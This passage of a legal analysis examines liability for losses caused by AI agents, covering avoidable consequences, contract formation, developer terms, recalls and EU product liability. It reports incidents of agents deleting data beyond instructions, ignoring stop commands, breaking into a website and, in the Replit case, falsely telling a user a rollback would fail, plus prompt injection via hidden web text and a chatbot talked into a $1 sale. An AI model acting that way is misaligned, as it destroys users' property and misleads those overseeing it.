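American lawyers disagree about which approach is right. Green and Sprague, in *Rescuing Avoidable Consequences From The Clutches of Remedies*, favour sharing the loss. They point out that 46 states have adopted comparative fault because it seemed unfair to put a loss on one person when two had acted unreasonably, and they see the same unfairness in making the injured party bear all of the loss it could have avoided.

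The American Law Institute has supported both approaches to avoidable loss. *Tort Law's Temporality Impasse* (Abraham and White, 2025) recounts that the institute's 1999 Restatement on apportioning liability applied comparative fault. More than 20 years later, the drafters of a new volume on remedies proposed the traditional rule, apparently without realising that the institute had abandoned it. In 2022 members voted 36 to 33 against a motion to follow the 1999 approach. They approved the finished volume in May 2026 (American Law Institute, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* announcement, 2026).

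Abraham and White find no persuasive reason for treating the two kinds of carelessness so differently. But the traditional rule has some merit when agents cause the damage. Once the company has received a clear warning, it may be the only party able to restore the list, and making it bear all the avoidable loss gives it the strongest reason to act quickly. A court that thinks the warning was vague or the deadline harsh can already find that the company acted reasonably.

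### What is reasonable for users of agents

Switching off an agent that has started deleting things usually takes little effort or money, so a deployer that leaves it running will struggle to justify the choice. Suppose Hallam is now the victim. On Monday it discovers that Corvid's agent has deleted $10,000 worth of Hallam's records, but it leaves the agent running, and on Tuesday the agent deletes another $90,000 worth. If a court followed *Thrifty-Tel*, Hallam could probably recover only the first $10,000 from Corvid.

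Switching the agent off can also be expensive. If the agent handles all of Hallam's dispatching and Hallam spends $5,000 on temporary staff while it is off, Hallam can add that cost to its claim. A pharmacy might reasonably keep an agent running with permission to read prescriptions but not change them, if a complete stop would leave patients without medicine. Corvid couldn't defeat the claim just by showing that a full shutdown would have worked better.

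Stop commands don't always work. The user who kept telling an agent to stop while it emptied a Gmail inbox made a reasonable effort to limit the loss, and the damages would not be reduced because that effort failed. PocketOS lost its database in about nine seconds and had no time to make such an effort.

Revoking access is a separate task from stopping the agent. An agent may have saved a password, started another agent or left a file at a public web address, and all of these can outlast it. A reasonable deployer would cancel the agent's passwords and access keys and take down any public links. Tarn can't switch off Hallam's agent, but it can change the stolen password and block the account.

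Restoring the data quickly is sensible, but writing over a damaged disk may destroy evidence, or deleted files that a specialist could still recover. Taking a day to copy the disk and the logs first should count as reasonable. The victim should also check for itself whether recovery is possible. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's live database. According to the agent's messages, a rollback would not work, but it worked when Lemkin tried it. At the time, a user who believed the agent and spent weeks rebuilding the data might have had a good excuse. Agents' accounts of their own actions are now well known to be unreliable, so it seems a business should at least ask the provider's support staff whether the data can be recovered.

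A court would probably expect any business to keep a recent backup of important data, since disks fail and criminals encrypt files even where no agents are involved. A deployer that lets an agent change its only copy takes an additional risk, and the risk is nearly as great if the agent can delete the backup. Tarn doesn't have to prepare for Hallam's agent in particular, but it would find it hard to justify having no copy of its bookings when it stores other people's food.

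### How mock jurors divide the fault

A jury may have to decide how much a missing backup matters when the agent can't be legally at fault. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment with 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant judged two of four invented cases. In every case, someone had used an AI system and a victim had lost $100,000, but it wasn't always clear that the AI system had contributed to the loss.

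In one case, an online electronics shop shares a server with a neighbouring restaurant. The server company recommends its free backups in two emails, which the shop owner ignores. The restaurant owner then gives an agent the server password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes all order data more than a week old, most of which belongs to the shop.

Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the company that built and supplied the AI, its user and the AI system itself. Next, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, the researchers explained some of the legal rules for calculating payments based on fault, and participants divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

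At the first stage, 36% of participants who passed a check on the facts blamed the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the shop's data because it hadn't checked with anyone first. The participant didn't want to blame the company that made the agent separately.

Participants had blamed the AI system in 97 individual answers. When they could no longer blame it, they moved a noticeable part of its share of the blame to the user or the victim in 71 of those answers (73%). That part went only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

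That figure overstates the shift, because removing the AI system and scaling up everyone else's share proportionally also raises the victim's percentage. The company still received less of the blame than under proportional scaling in 26 of 95 answers (27%), and the victim received more in 13 of those. One participant had assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. Without the AI system, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. Under comparative fault, that victim would recover $75,000. If the company had taken on the AI system's whole share, the victim would have recovered $90,000.

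After the AI system dropped out, participants on average assigned the shop owner 41% of the fault for the lost shop data, which would leave him with about $59,000. But in one group of 51 answers to this case, 17 put his share between 50% and 70%, which would leave him with nothing in a state that bars recovery at 50% fault.

Explaining the rules had little effect on participants' answers. Among those who learned about a rule with a cut-off, such as the 50% bar, 3.9% of answers crossed the cut-off, compared with 2.3% in the group that learned about rules without one. None of the four rules had a clear effect alone, though together they moved results slightly in the victim's favour. One participant lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to save the owner's claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

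Real jurors discuss a case together and hear lawyers argue it, so these percentages are only a rough guide to verdicts. The second stage had no comparison group, so some people may have changed their answers just because the researchers asked again. The participants were judging what victims did before the damage, so the experiment can't show how jurors would treat a company that took ten days to restore its data.

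It does suggest that a defendant could benefit from describing its agent as an independent actor, even in California, where it can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence. Nguyen and colleagues propose making careless suppliers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect from whichever has money. They acknowledge that this would not help in the 23 answers where the AI system's share of the blame went only to the victim.

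## Mistaken transactions, contract notices and indemnities

An agent can also cost its deployer money without damaging anything, for example by ordering the wrong quantity, selling at the wrong price or promising a refund that the deployer does not offer. The deployer usually has to honour the deal unless the other side knew, or should have known, of the mistake. If the developer is to blame, what the deployer can recover depends largely on their contract, and standard terms tend to leave the deployer with most of the loss.

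### When an agent's order is binding

Almost every American state has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that gives electronic contracts the same legal standing as paper ones. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what the agents were doing. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, by the law firm Proskauer, notes that the Act applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. Ordering through a website would normally show that agreement.

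Suppose Dana asks Hallam Freight's AI agent to buy 20 rolls of pallet wrap, and the agent orders 2,000 from an American supplier's automated website. Hallam probably has a binding contract for all 2,000, and it can't get out of that contract just by showing that Dana never saw the order.

The drafters thought of an electronic agent as a tool that could act only within its programming. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce agents that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. The definition covers any program that acts independently without review by an individual, so today's agents easily qualify.

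### Escaping a mistaken order

Section 10 protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's agent. Suppose Dana is shopping at home and tells a shop's sales agent that she wants 20 tins of paint when she means 2. The agent accepts the order without giving her a chance to correct it. She can cancel if she meets three conditions:

- When she learns of the error, she promptly tells the shop about it and says that she did not intend to place that order.
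- She takes reasonable steps to return the paint, following the shop's reasonable instructions.
- She has not used the paint or benefited from it in any other way.

The third condition rules out purchases that nobody can undo. If Dana buys a market report and reads it, she has had the benefit even if she deletes the file.

A shop can avoid such cancellations by showing customers a confirmation screen, but it can't remove the right to cancel in its terms and conditions. Britain's electronic commerce regulations of 2002 similarly let customers cancel if a website gave them no way to correct typing errors.

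This right does not apply when the buyer's own agent makes the mistake. If Dana's shopping agent orders 20 tins by mistake, she has less protection than if she had mistyped the number herself. This rule is defensible for a business, which chose the agent and could have limited its spending, but it is harsh on a consumer who trusted a product that was sold to do her shopping. In the EU and the UK, consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days for any reason, so it seldom matters there who made the mistake.

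Businesses can use another part of section 10. If Hallam and its supplier agree on a procedure for checking unusually large orders, and Hallam follows its side but the supplier skips the check, Hallam can cancel an order that the check would have caught.

Otherwise Hallam must rely on the general law of mistake. In the United States, a party can often cancel a contract over a basic mistake if the other side had reason to know about it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, unless the mistaken party had accepted the risk of that mistake. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a newspaper misprinted a dealer's price for a used Jaguar as $25,995 instead of $37,995. California's highest court allowed the dealer to cancel the sale even though the customer had not known about the misprint.

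English law is stricter and generally releases a party from a mistaken contract only if the other side knew of the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted a price for hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece. The buyer could not enforce the deal because he must have realised the quote was a mistake.

Hallam would have a good argument if it had bought 20 rolls a month from the same supplier for years, but a new customer who orders 2,000 may need that many. Hallam should also avoid using the extra wrap once it discovers the mistake. Frankfurt Kurnit explain that a company that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act may be taken to have authorised it, which is called ratification.

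### The UN model law on unexpected actions

In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. That person would usually be the deployer, even if another company runs the software. The deployer can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

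Article 8, which countries may leave out, softens this. The other party can't rely on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. Unlike the special right in section 10 of the American Act, Article 8 covers an agent's own mistakes and does not require prompt notice or the return of goods.

The first condition may become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known. A supplier could argue that any business using an agent in 2026 should expect it to occasionally get a quantity wrong. The publicity that helps a claimant prove foreseeability in tort would then count against a deployer trying to cancel a contract. A court could avoid this result by asking whether Hallam should have expected an order of roughly that size, rather than whether it knew that agents make mistakes.

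### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Most of these rules depend on what the other party knew. If that party was also using a program, perhaps nobody on either side knew about the deal. The leading case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders, so the program could no longer get prices from other exchanges. With few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

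That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed its software to use a price of 10 bitcoins per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible, and B2C2 sued.

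The majority ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim. Both programs had worked as programmed, so the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, knew between writing the software and the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that anyone who accepted his price must be making a mistake, and whether he meant to take advantage of it. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 against unexpected events, and he didn't know about the fault at Quoine. The majority also thought the two customers were mistaken only about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract.

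Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance described computers as "outworkers, not overlords" and thought B2C2 should not keep a windfall that it could easily return.

The majority designed its test for deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input, and it would work badly for AI agents. Suppose Hallam's agent sees refrigerated trailers listed at £300 instead of £30,000 and buys ten. Nobody at Hallam or Corvid had thought about trailer prices, so a court looking for a programmer's guilty knowledge would find none, and the seller would lose £297,000. Under Mance's test, the seller could cancel the sale because any haulier would recognise the mistake. His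 test suits agents better, partly because Hallam would gain no advantage by leaving its agent's purchases unchecked.

Even under the majority's test, Hallam would have a weak case if Dana saw the price before the agent paid and let the purchase go ahead. The judges would consider what the person running the program learned before the contract was made, as well as what the programmer knew.

### Promises made by a chatbot

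A deployer can also be liable for what its agent tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, the airline tried to blame its chatbot for misinforming a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

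The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$812.02, which included C$650.88 for the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, the tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a binding promise.

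Before the case, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund but offered a C$200 coupon.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and the customer's reliance has to be reasonable. In December 2023 a man persuaded a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a new Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, but he would have had great difficulty convincing a judge that he believed the offer was genuine.

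### Telling the supplier about a breach

When a faulty agent causes a loss, its deployer can lose a claim against the developer by reporting the fault too late. The Uniform Commercial Code, which American states have adopted with some variations, governs sales of goods. Under section 2-607(3)(a), reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Section 2--607. Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach*, a buyer who has accepted goods must notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers, or should have discovered, a breach, or "be barred from any remedy".

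The section does not require the seller to tell the buyer anything. If Corvid learns that its agent has been deleting customers' records, the section does not require it to warn Hallam. But if Hallam fails to read its logs for six months, Corvid could argue that Hallam should have found the fault earlier and has lost its claim.

A buyer can lose this way even if the seller was clearly in the wrong. The State Bar of Michigan describes a surcharge dispute in which a jury found that the seller had overcharged the buyer, but that the buyer had taken too long to discover and report it. Henning and Lawrence, in *A Unified Rationale for Section 2-607(3)(A) Notification*, call it draconian to deny any remedy because of a faulty notice. They add that courts can soften the rule considerably, since it doesn't define a reasonable time or specify what the notice must contain.

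#### Whether an agent counts as goods

It is doubtful whether this rule covers most agents. Gottlieb (2015) used the example of faulty autopilot software to show that it was unclear whether American courts would treat software as goods, governed by the Code, or as a service, governed by the common law. Courts in many states decide by whether goods or services predominate in the contract. According to LexBlog, the security company AVG argued that its PC TuneUp program was a service, but the court disagreed.

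PC TuneUp ran on the customer's computer, but most agents run on the supplier's servers and customers pay by subscription, which looks more like a service. An English court reached that conclusion about hosted software in *Kompaktwerk v LivePerson* (2024), which Cook discusses in *SaaS passes “the Ronseal test”*. According to Trethowans' *Time-limited SaaS subscriptions are not ‘sales of goods'*, the court reasoned that the customer gets limited access to the software and never owns it.

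If Hallam's agent counts as a service, late notice does not automatically bar Hallam's claim in the United States, though Hallam still can't recover losses it could reasonably have avoided. But Hallam can't rely on the Code's implied promises about the quality of goods, so it would have to show that Corvid was careless or broke an express promise in the contract.

Hallam should therefore report a fault promptly, whichever law applies, and say plainly that it considers the fault a breach. In *Amenity Analytics, Inc. v. Magnifi, LLC*, a New York Supreme Court case, a software supplier and its customer disputed whether the customer had given adequate notice that the software did not work.

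The notice must also go to the right place. Under section 15 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, unless the parties agree otherwise, a message counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient has designated or uses for messages of that type, even if nobody reads it. A warning from Corvid to the address in Hallam's contract could therefore take effect on Friday night, although nobody reads it until Monday. A complaint that Dana types into Corvid's support chatbot might have no legal effect if the contract gives another address for notices.

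### What two developers promise their customers

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's commercial terms, the companies' standard contracts for business customers, divided responsibility in much the same way.

The customer had to do most of the monitoring. Both contracts made the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suited its purpose and whether a person should review the output before using it. OpenAI's contract also made the customer responsible for activity under its account.

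Both companies agreed to tell customers about security breaches affecting personal data processed on the customers' behalf, which European law already requires. Neither made a general promise to warn customers about every newly discovered way an agent might damage their systems, and neither promised to restore a database that an agent had deleted from a customer's own servers.

Each company also generally limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Each promised to cover customers' liability (an indemnity) for claims that the service infringed intellectual property rights, such as copyright. The indemnity would not have covered a claim by a warehouse whose bookings an agent had deleted.

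Customers indemnified the companies in return, including for some claims arising from use that broke the companies' rules. Both companies revise their terms, and large customers can negotiate their own, so a deployer has to check the version it agreed to.

### How a cap divides the repair cost

Suppose Hallam pays Corvid £2,000 a month under a similar contract, and Corvid's carelessness causes the agent to delete Hallam's customer database. Hallam spends £90,000 on the repair, made up of £50,000 for a recovery specialist and £40,000 for temporary staff who re-enter the missing records. It also loses £30,000 of profit.

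Corvid's liability is limited to 12 × £2,000 = £24,000. Hallam must bear the other £66,000 of the repair cost, about 73%, even though Corvid was entirely at fault. It also bears the lost profit, so it is £96,000 worse off in all. Newer customers do even worse because they have paid less:

| Time as a customer | Fees in the previous 12 months | Corvid pays at most | Repair cost left with Hallam |
|---|---|---|---|
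| 3 months | £6,000 | £6,000 | £84,000 (93%) |
| 12 months | £24,000 | £24,000 | £66,000 (73%) |
| 3 years | £24,000 | £24,000 | £66,000 (73%) |

The subscription fee is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. A cheap agent that can change every record is far more dangerous than an expensive one that can only read them. The cap would cover this repair only if Hallam paid at least £7,500 a month. Corvid might even argue that it owes nothing, since vendors' terms can exclude lost data, as Anthropic's did.

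Developers have a reasonable case for some limit on their liability. Corvid can't see how valuable Hallam's records are or whether Hallam has a backup, and it couldn't offer a £2,000 subscription if it faced unlimited liability to every customer. A cap several times higher for data loss would still give Corvid a stronger reason to prevent deletions. Frankfurt Kurnit suggest that deployers ask for indemnities against harm from "unauthorized autonomous conduct". They also expect developers to make human oversight a condition of the contract, in which case Hallam might lose its protection by leaving the agent to run alone over a weekend.

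Courts do not enforce every cap on liability. In England, a cap in a company's standard terms generally has to be reasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977. Judges consider factors such as the parties' bargaining power and which of them could have insured against the loss.

In New York, a liability cap does not protect a company from the consequences of its gross negligence. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher for a company that monitored a skyscraper's fire alarm ignored signals from the building, apparently because he thought the system was out of service. New York's highest court held that the contract would not protect the company if this was gross negligence, and left that question for trial. A deployer could use the same argument against a developer whose staff ignored alerts that its agents were deleting customers' data.

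### Why outsiders can ignore the cap

Since none of these terms bind Tarn Cold Storage, the cap doesn't limit its claim. If Tarn proves that Corvid's negligence caused it a recoverable loss of £100,000, Corvid owes the full amount, not £24,000.

Once Corvid has paid, it may claim the £100,000 back under Hallam's indemnity if Hallam broke Corvid's rules by giving the agent access to an inbox full of passwords. Contracts often exempt indemnities from the cap, so Hallam could end up paying for the whole incident, even though Corvid's carelessness contributed to it. If Hallam can't pay, Corvid bears the loss and Tarn keeps its money.

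## Product recall and duties after sale

The same agent is still working for Corvid's other customers and could make the same mistake for any of them, whoever ends up paying Tarn Cold Storage. Manufacturers of physical goods face this problem when they discover a fault after selling thousands of units, and the law mainly deals with it through recalls. A developer can correct an agent on its own servers far more easily than a carmaker can correct a car. But few recall laws cover agents, and nobody can reliably recall a model that people have downloaded.

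### How a recall works for physical goods

Suppose a company has sold 10,000 electric heaters and a customer sends it a photograph of a melted plug. The company has to find out whether this was a single bad plug or a design fault, report a fault to the regulator and assess how likely it is to hurt someone. It often has to report before it finishes the assessment, so that the regulator can check its view of the risk. If the risk is serious enough, the company publishes a notice and offers a remedy, usually a free repair, a replacement or a refund.

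In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most household goods. Manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. A company that is unsure may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The report is not an admission, and the company may deny in it that the product is defective.

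The CPSC's rules also treat a company as having information once it reaches an employee who could be expected to appreciate its significance, and they normally allow five days for it to reach the chief executive. A developer under similar rules would struggle to argue that an alert did not count until senior staff had seen it. In 2023 the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, mostly for being slow to report that one of its treadmills was pulling people and pets underneath it.

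The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices.

| Regulator | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer | Information suggesting a substantial hazard | 24 hours |
| NHTSA | Manufacturer of the vehicle or equipment | Deciding that there is a safety defect | 5 working days |
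| FDA | Device manufacturer | Death, serious injury or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
| FDA | Device manufacturer | Starting a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days |
| FDA | Hospital or similar facility | Death or serious injury | 10 working days |

A manufacturer could extend the vehicle deadline by delaying its decision that a defect exists, so NHTSA counts from when the manufacturer knew or should have known about the defect. General Motors paid $35 million in 2014 for its late report of an ignition switch fault that some of its staff had known about for years.

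The device rules would probably suit agents best. They cover malfunctions that hurt nobody but could if they happened again. They also require hospitals to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries, so the company that can correct the product learns of them. Hallam Freight has no comparable duty to tell Corvid about Tarn.

None of these American rules covers Hallam's scheduling agent. The vehicle or device rules can apply to an agent that steers a car or helps a doctor choose a dose, but no federal recall statute deals with software that only deletes business records.

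### Warning customers after the sale

Where no recall statute applies, tort law may still require a seller to act. Section 10 of the American Law Institute's third Restatement on products liability (1998) makes a seller liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. All four of these conditions must hold:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property.
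2. The seller can identify those who need a warning and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get an effective warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

A company that sold lathes in the 1970s may not know who owns them now, so a claim against it could easily fail on the second or third condition. Corvid has an email address for every subscriber and can put a warning on the screen where Dana types her instructions. If ten customers have reported that the agent deletes live bookings when asked to remove duplicates, Corvid will find it hard to justify not warning the others. Hallam could act on the warning within minutes by removing the agent's permission to delete.

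The first condition is harder to meet. The claimant has to show a risk to people or property, and courts disagree about whether business data is property. Corvid must also have known about the risk, or been at fault for not knowing. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability has the perverse effect of discouraging leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. The words "should know" make deliberate ignorance less attractive, but the claimant still has to prove what a reasonable investigation would have found.

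Section 10 would help Tarn little. Corvid couldn't have warned Tarn before the break-in because it couldn't have predicted which third parties its agent would visit. Corvid could warn Tarn after seeing its name in a log, but to require that, a court would have to extend a duty designed mainly for a product's owners and users to a company that never used the agent.

American states do not all follow section 10. Iowa's highest court adopted it in *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), after the wing of a farm cultivator fell on a man. Some other states require a warning only if the product was already defective when sold. That test is awkward to apply to an AI agent sold by subscription, because the developer may have replaced its model several times since the customer signed up.

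The duty to recall is much narrower. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically required a recall under a statute or regulation, or if the seller voluntarily starts one and carries it out carelessly. The drafters worried that manufacturers would face enormous costs if every safety improvement obliged them to recall older products.

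That worry is much less persuasive for Corvid, which can change every customer's agent from its own office, than for a company that would have to find and refit thousands of lathes. Still, as section 11 stands, Corvid could warn its customers and leave the fault in place without breaching any duty to recall. It might be liable on another basis, such as negligence in continuing to run a service it knows is dangerous. Section 11 could apply if Corvid announces a correction and carelessly misses a fifth of its customers.

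English negligence law can hold a manufacturer liable for failing to warn owners about a dangerous fault it discovers after sale. In *Walton v British Leyland* (1978), a carmaker knew that wheels were coming off some Austin Allegros. It told its dealers but not the owners, and the court held it liable to a couple hurt when their car lost a wheel. A developer that tells only the companies reselling its agent about a dangerous fault could face similar liability.

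### Whether an agent is a product

These duties depend on the agent being a product. The 1998 Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property, and lets courts include other things whose distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible property. It excludes services. An agent sold by monthly subscription has some features of both a product and a service, and American courts have not settled which it is.

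In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool for estimating the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. The tool gave judges information and recommendations, which the court did not consider comparable to physical goods.

A federal court in Florida reached the opposite conclusion in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the company's chatbot app. The court treated the app as a product to the extent that her claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling came at an early stage and the parties later settled, so it is a weak precedent.

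The distinction in *Garcia* would help people harmed by an agent's actions. Tarn would complain that the agent could delete bookings without asking anyone, which is a matter of design. But product liability law generally excludes purely financial loss, so Tarn would not recover its lost fees even if it won this argument.

Ramakrishnan identifies several situations that product liability law does not easily cover, including the open release of a model and a developer's internal use of it. Internal use matters for most of the 2026 incidents. OpenAI had not sold anyone the agent that broke into the Medicare site, so no post-sale duty could arise. Congress could settle part of the question by passing the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the bill would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers.

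In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation has applied since December 2024 to consumer products, except where more specific safety law governs the same risk. It defines a product as an item intended for consumers or likely to be used by them, including one supplied as part of a service. This plainly includes a toy with an agent inside, but it is less clear that an agent sold by itself is an "item".

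If an AI agent is a product under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, a developer that learns its agent is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, as appropriate, and must inform consumers and the authorities. After a recall, consumers generally have a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not play down the risk with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". The regulation protects people's health and safety, so an agent that wipes somebody's tax records is not dangerous under it unless the loss also puts the person's health or safety at risk.

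### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

For compensation claims in the EU, the new Product Liability Directive largely settles whether software is a product. It covers software on the developer's servers as well as on the customer's computer, so Corvid's subscription agent counts as a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* points out that a correction to the text changed this date from 9 December.

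A toaster sold before the new directive applies stays under the 1985 directive, but an AI agent launched at the same time may not. The new directive's introductory text treats a software update that substantially modifies a product as putting a new product on the market, so replacing the agent's model after the new rules take effect could bring the agent under them.

#### Which losses count

The directive covers the destruction or corruption of data. According to Covington (2025), it also covers psychological harm and property damage of any amount. Suppose Dana asks an agent to tidy up her laptop, and it deletes 9,000 family photographs and an address book that she uses for both friends and work. Dana can claim for the photographs if she has no free way of restoring them. She can't claim for the address book, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the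 owner also uses it privately.

The rule for other property is more generous. If the agent had destroyed Dana's laptop by overheating it, she could claim for the laptop even though she sometimes used it for work. The drafters excluded mixed-use data because they feared too many lawsuits.

If the agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, Dana could not use the directive to claim for the loss of privacy alone, though she might have a claim under data protection law. Even for deleted photographs, her compensation might be small. The directive leaves it to national law whether she can recover anything for their sentimental value, and 9,000 family photographs have almost no market value.

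#### Missing updates

Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, provided that this was within the manufacturer's control.

Suppose Corvid launches its agent in January 2027 and learns in March that hidden text on a web page can make the agent delete files. The agent deletes Dana's photographs in May, and Corvid doesn't finish a fix until June. Corvid can't defend against Dana's claim by showing that nobody knew of the trick in January. It would have a much better defense if it had offered the fix in April and Dana, running the agent on her own laptop, had ignored the update. A developer that hosts the agent installs updates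 itself, so it can seldom blame the customer.

The directive makes the manufacturer pay for some of the consequences of not supplying updates, but it does not require anyone to supply them. The EU's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act impose separate duties to correct faults and report vulnerabilities. Corvid could also argue that, while the agent was under its control, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence for certain products. The defence would probably fail anyway for an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the 2026 incidents made that risk widely known.

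A European court deciding whether a product was defective must consider any recall, although a recall does not prove a defect by itself. In American federal courts, Rule 407 usually keeps later repairs out of evidence. A European developer therefore has some reason to call its correction a routine update, which would make customers less likely to realize they should check for earlier damage.

#### Several companies liable for one agent

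If another firm builds a photo-sorting app on Corvid's model, that firm is liable as the app's manufacturer. Corvid is also liable if a defect in the model made the app defective. Dana can then claim the full sum from either. If Corvid is outside the EU, she may also be able to claim from the importer or Corvid's authorised representative.

A small software firm that supplies a component can agree by contract that the manufacturer won't recover its payments from the firm. This protects the firm from claims by its large customer, but not from claims by Dana. The manufacturer may then have to pay for a fault it could not have found, though it presumably took that into account when it agreed to the term.

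#### Which countries have adopted it

All 27 member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in June that only about a third had published draft bills. Dechert's *Expanded Product Liability in Europe* names Germany among those that had begun that process. With so many starting late, some are likely to miss the deadline.

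Delay would matter to claimants because a directive binds governments, and a private person generally can't enforce it directly against a company. If Dana's country misses the deadline, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that law can't be read to cover deleted photographs, Dana may have to seek compensation from the government instead of Corvid.

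CMS's *Transposition Time* notes that Northern Ireland must implement the directive even though it is not in the EU. Someone in Belfast whose photographs an agent deletes could therefore have a claim without proving carelessness, while someone in Liverpool using the same agent probably could not, because strict liability in England is unlikely to cover software sold on its own.

### What driverless cars show about software recalls

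Driverless cars provide the best evidence of how recall works for software that acts by itself. The manufacturer can usually update the whole fleet remotely, and NHTSA publishes the recall reports.

#### Cruise and the missing sentence

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software failed to detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

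NHTSA required Cruise to file a written report within one day, including what happened after the crash. Cruise staff tried to show officials a video the next morning, but technical problems kept the footage of the dragging from playing, and nobody mentioned the dragging. That afternoon's written report left it out, as did a second report on 11 October. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the day of the first report but did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November.

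Under NHTSA's September 2024 *Consent Order*, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and accepted at least two years of closer oversight, including reports every 90 days on its software updates and known traffic violations. Two months later, it admitted to a criminal charge of submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Cruise was fined $500,000, and prosecutors could revive the case within three years if it broke its agreement with them (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

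Both penalties were for the reports, and NHTSA expressly left its investigation of the driving software open. Handing over the video did not excuse the flaws in Cruise's written account. A developer that sends a regulator long agent logs with a vague summary may face the same problem. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and sharing some legally privileged documents.

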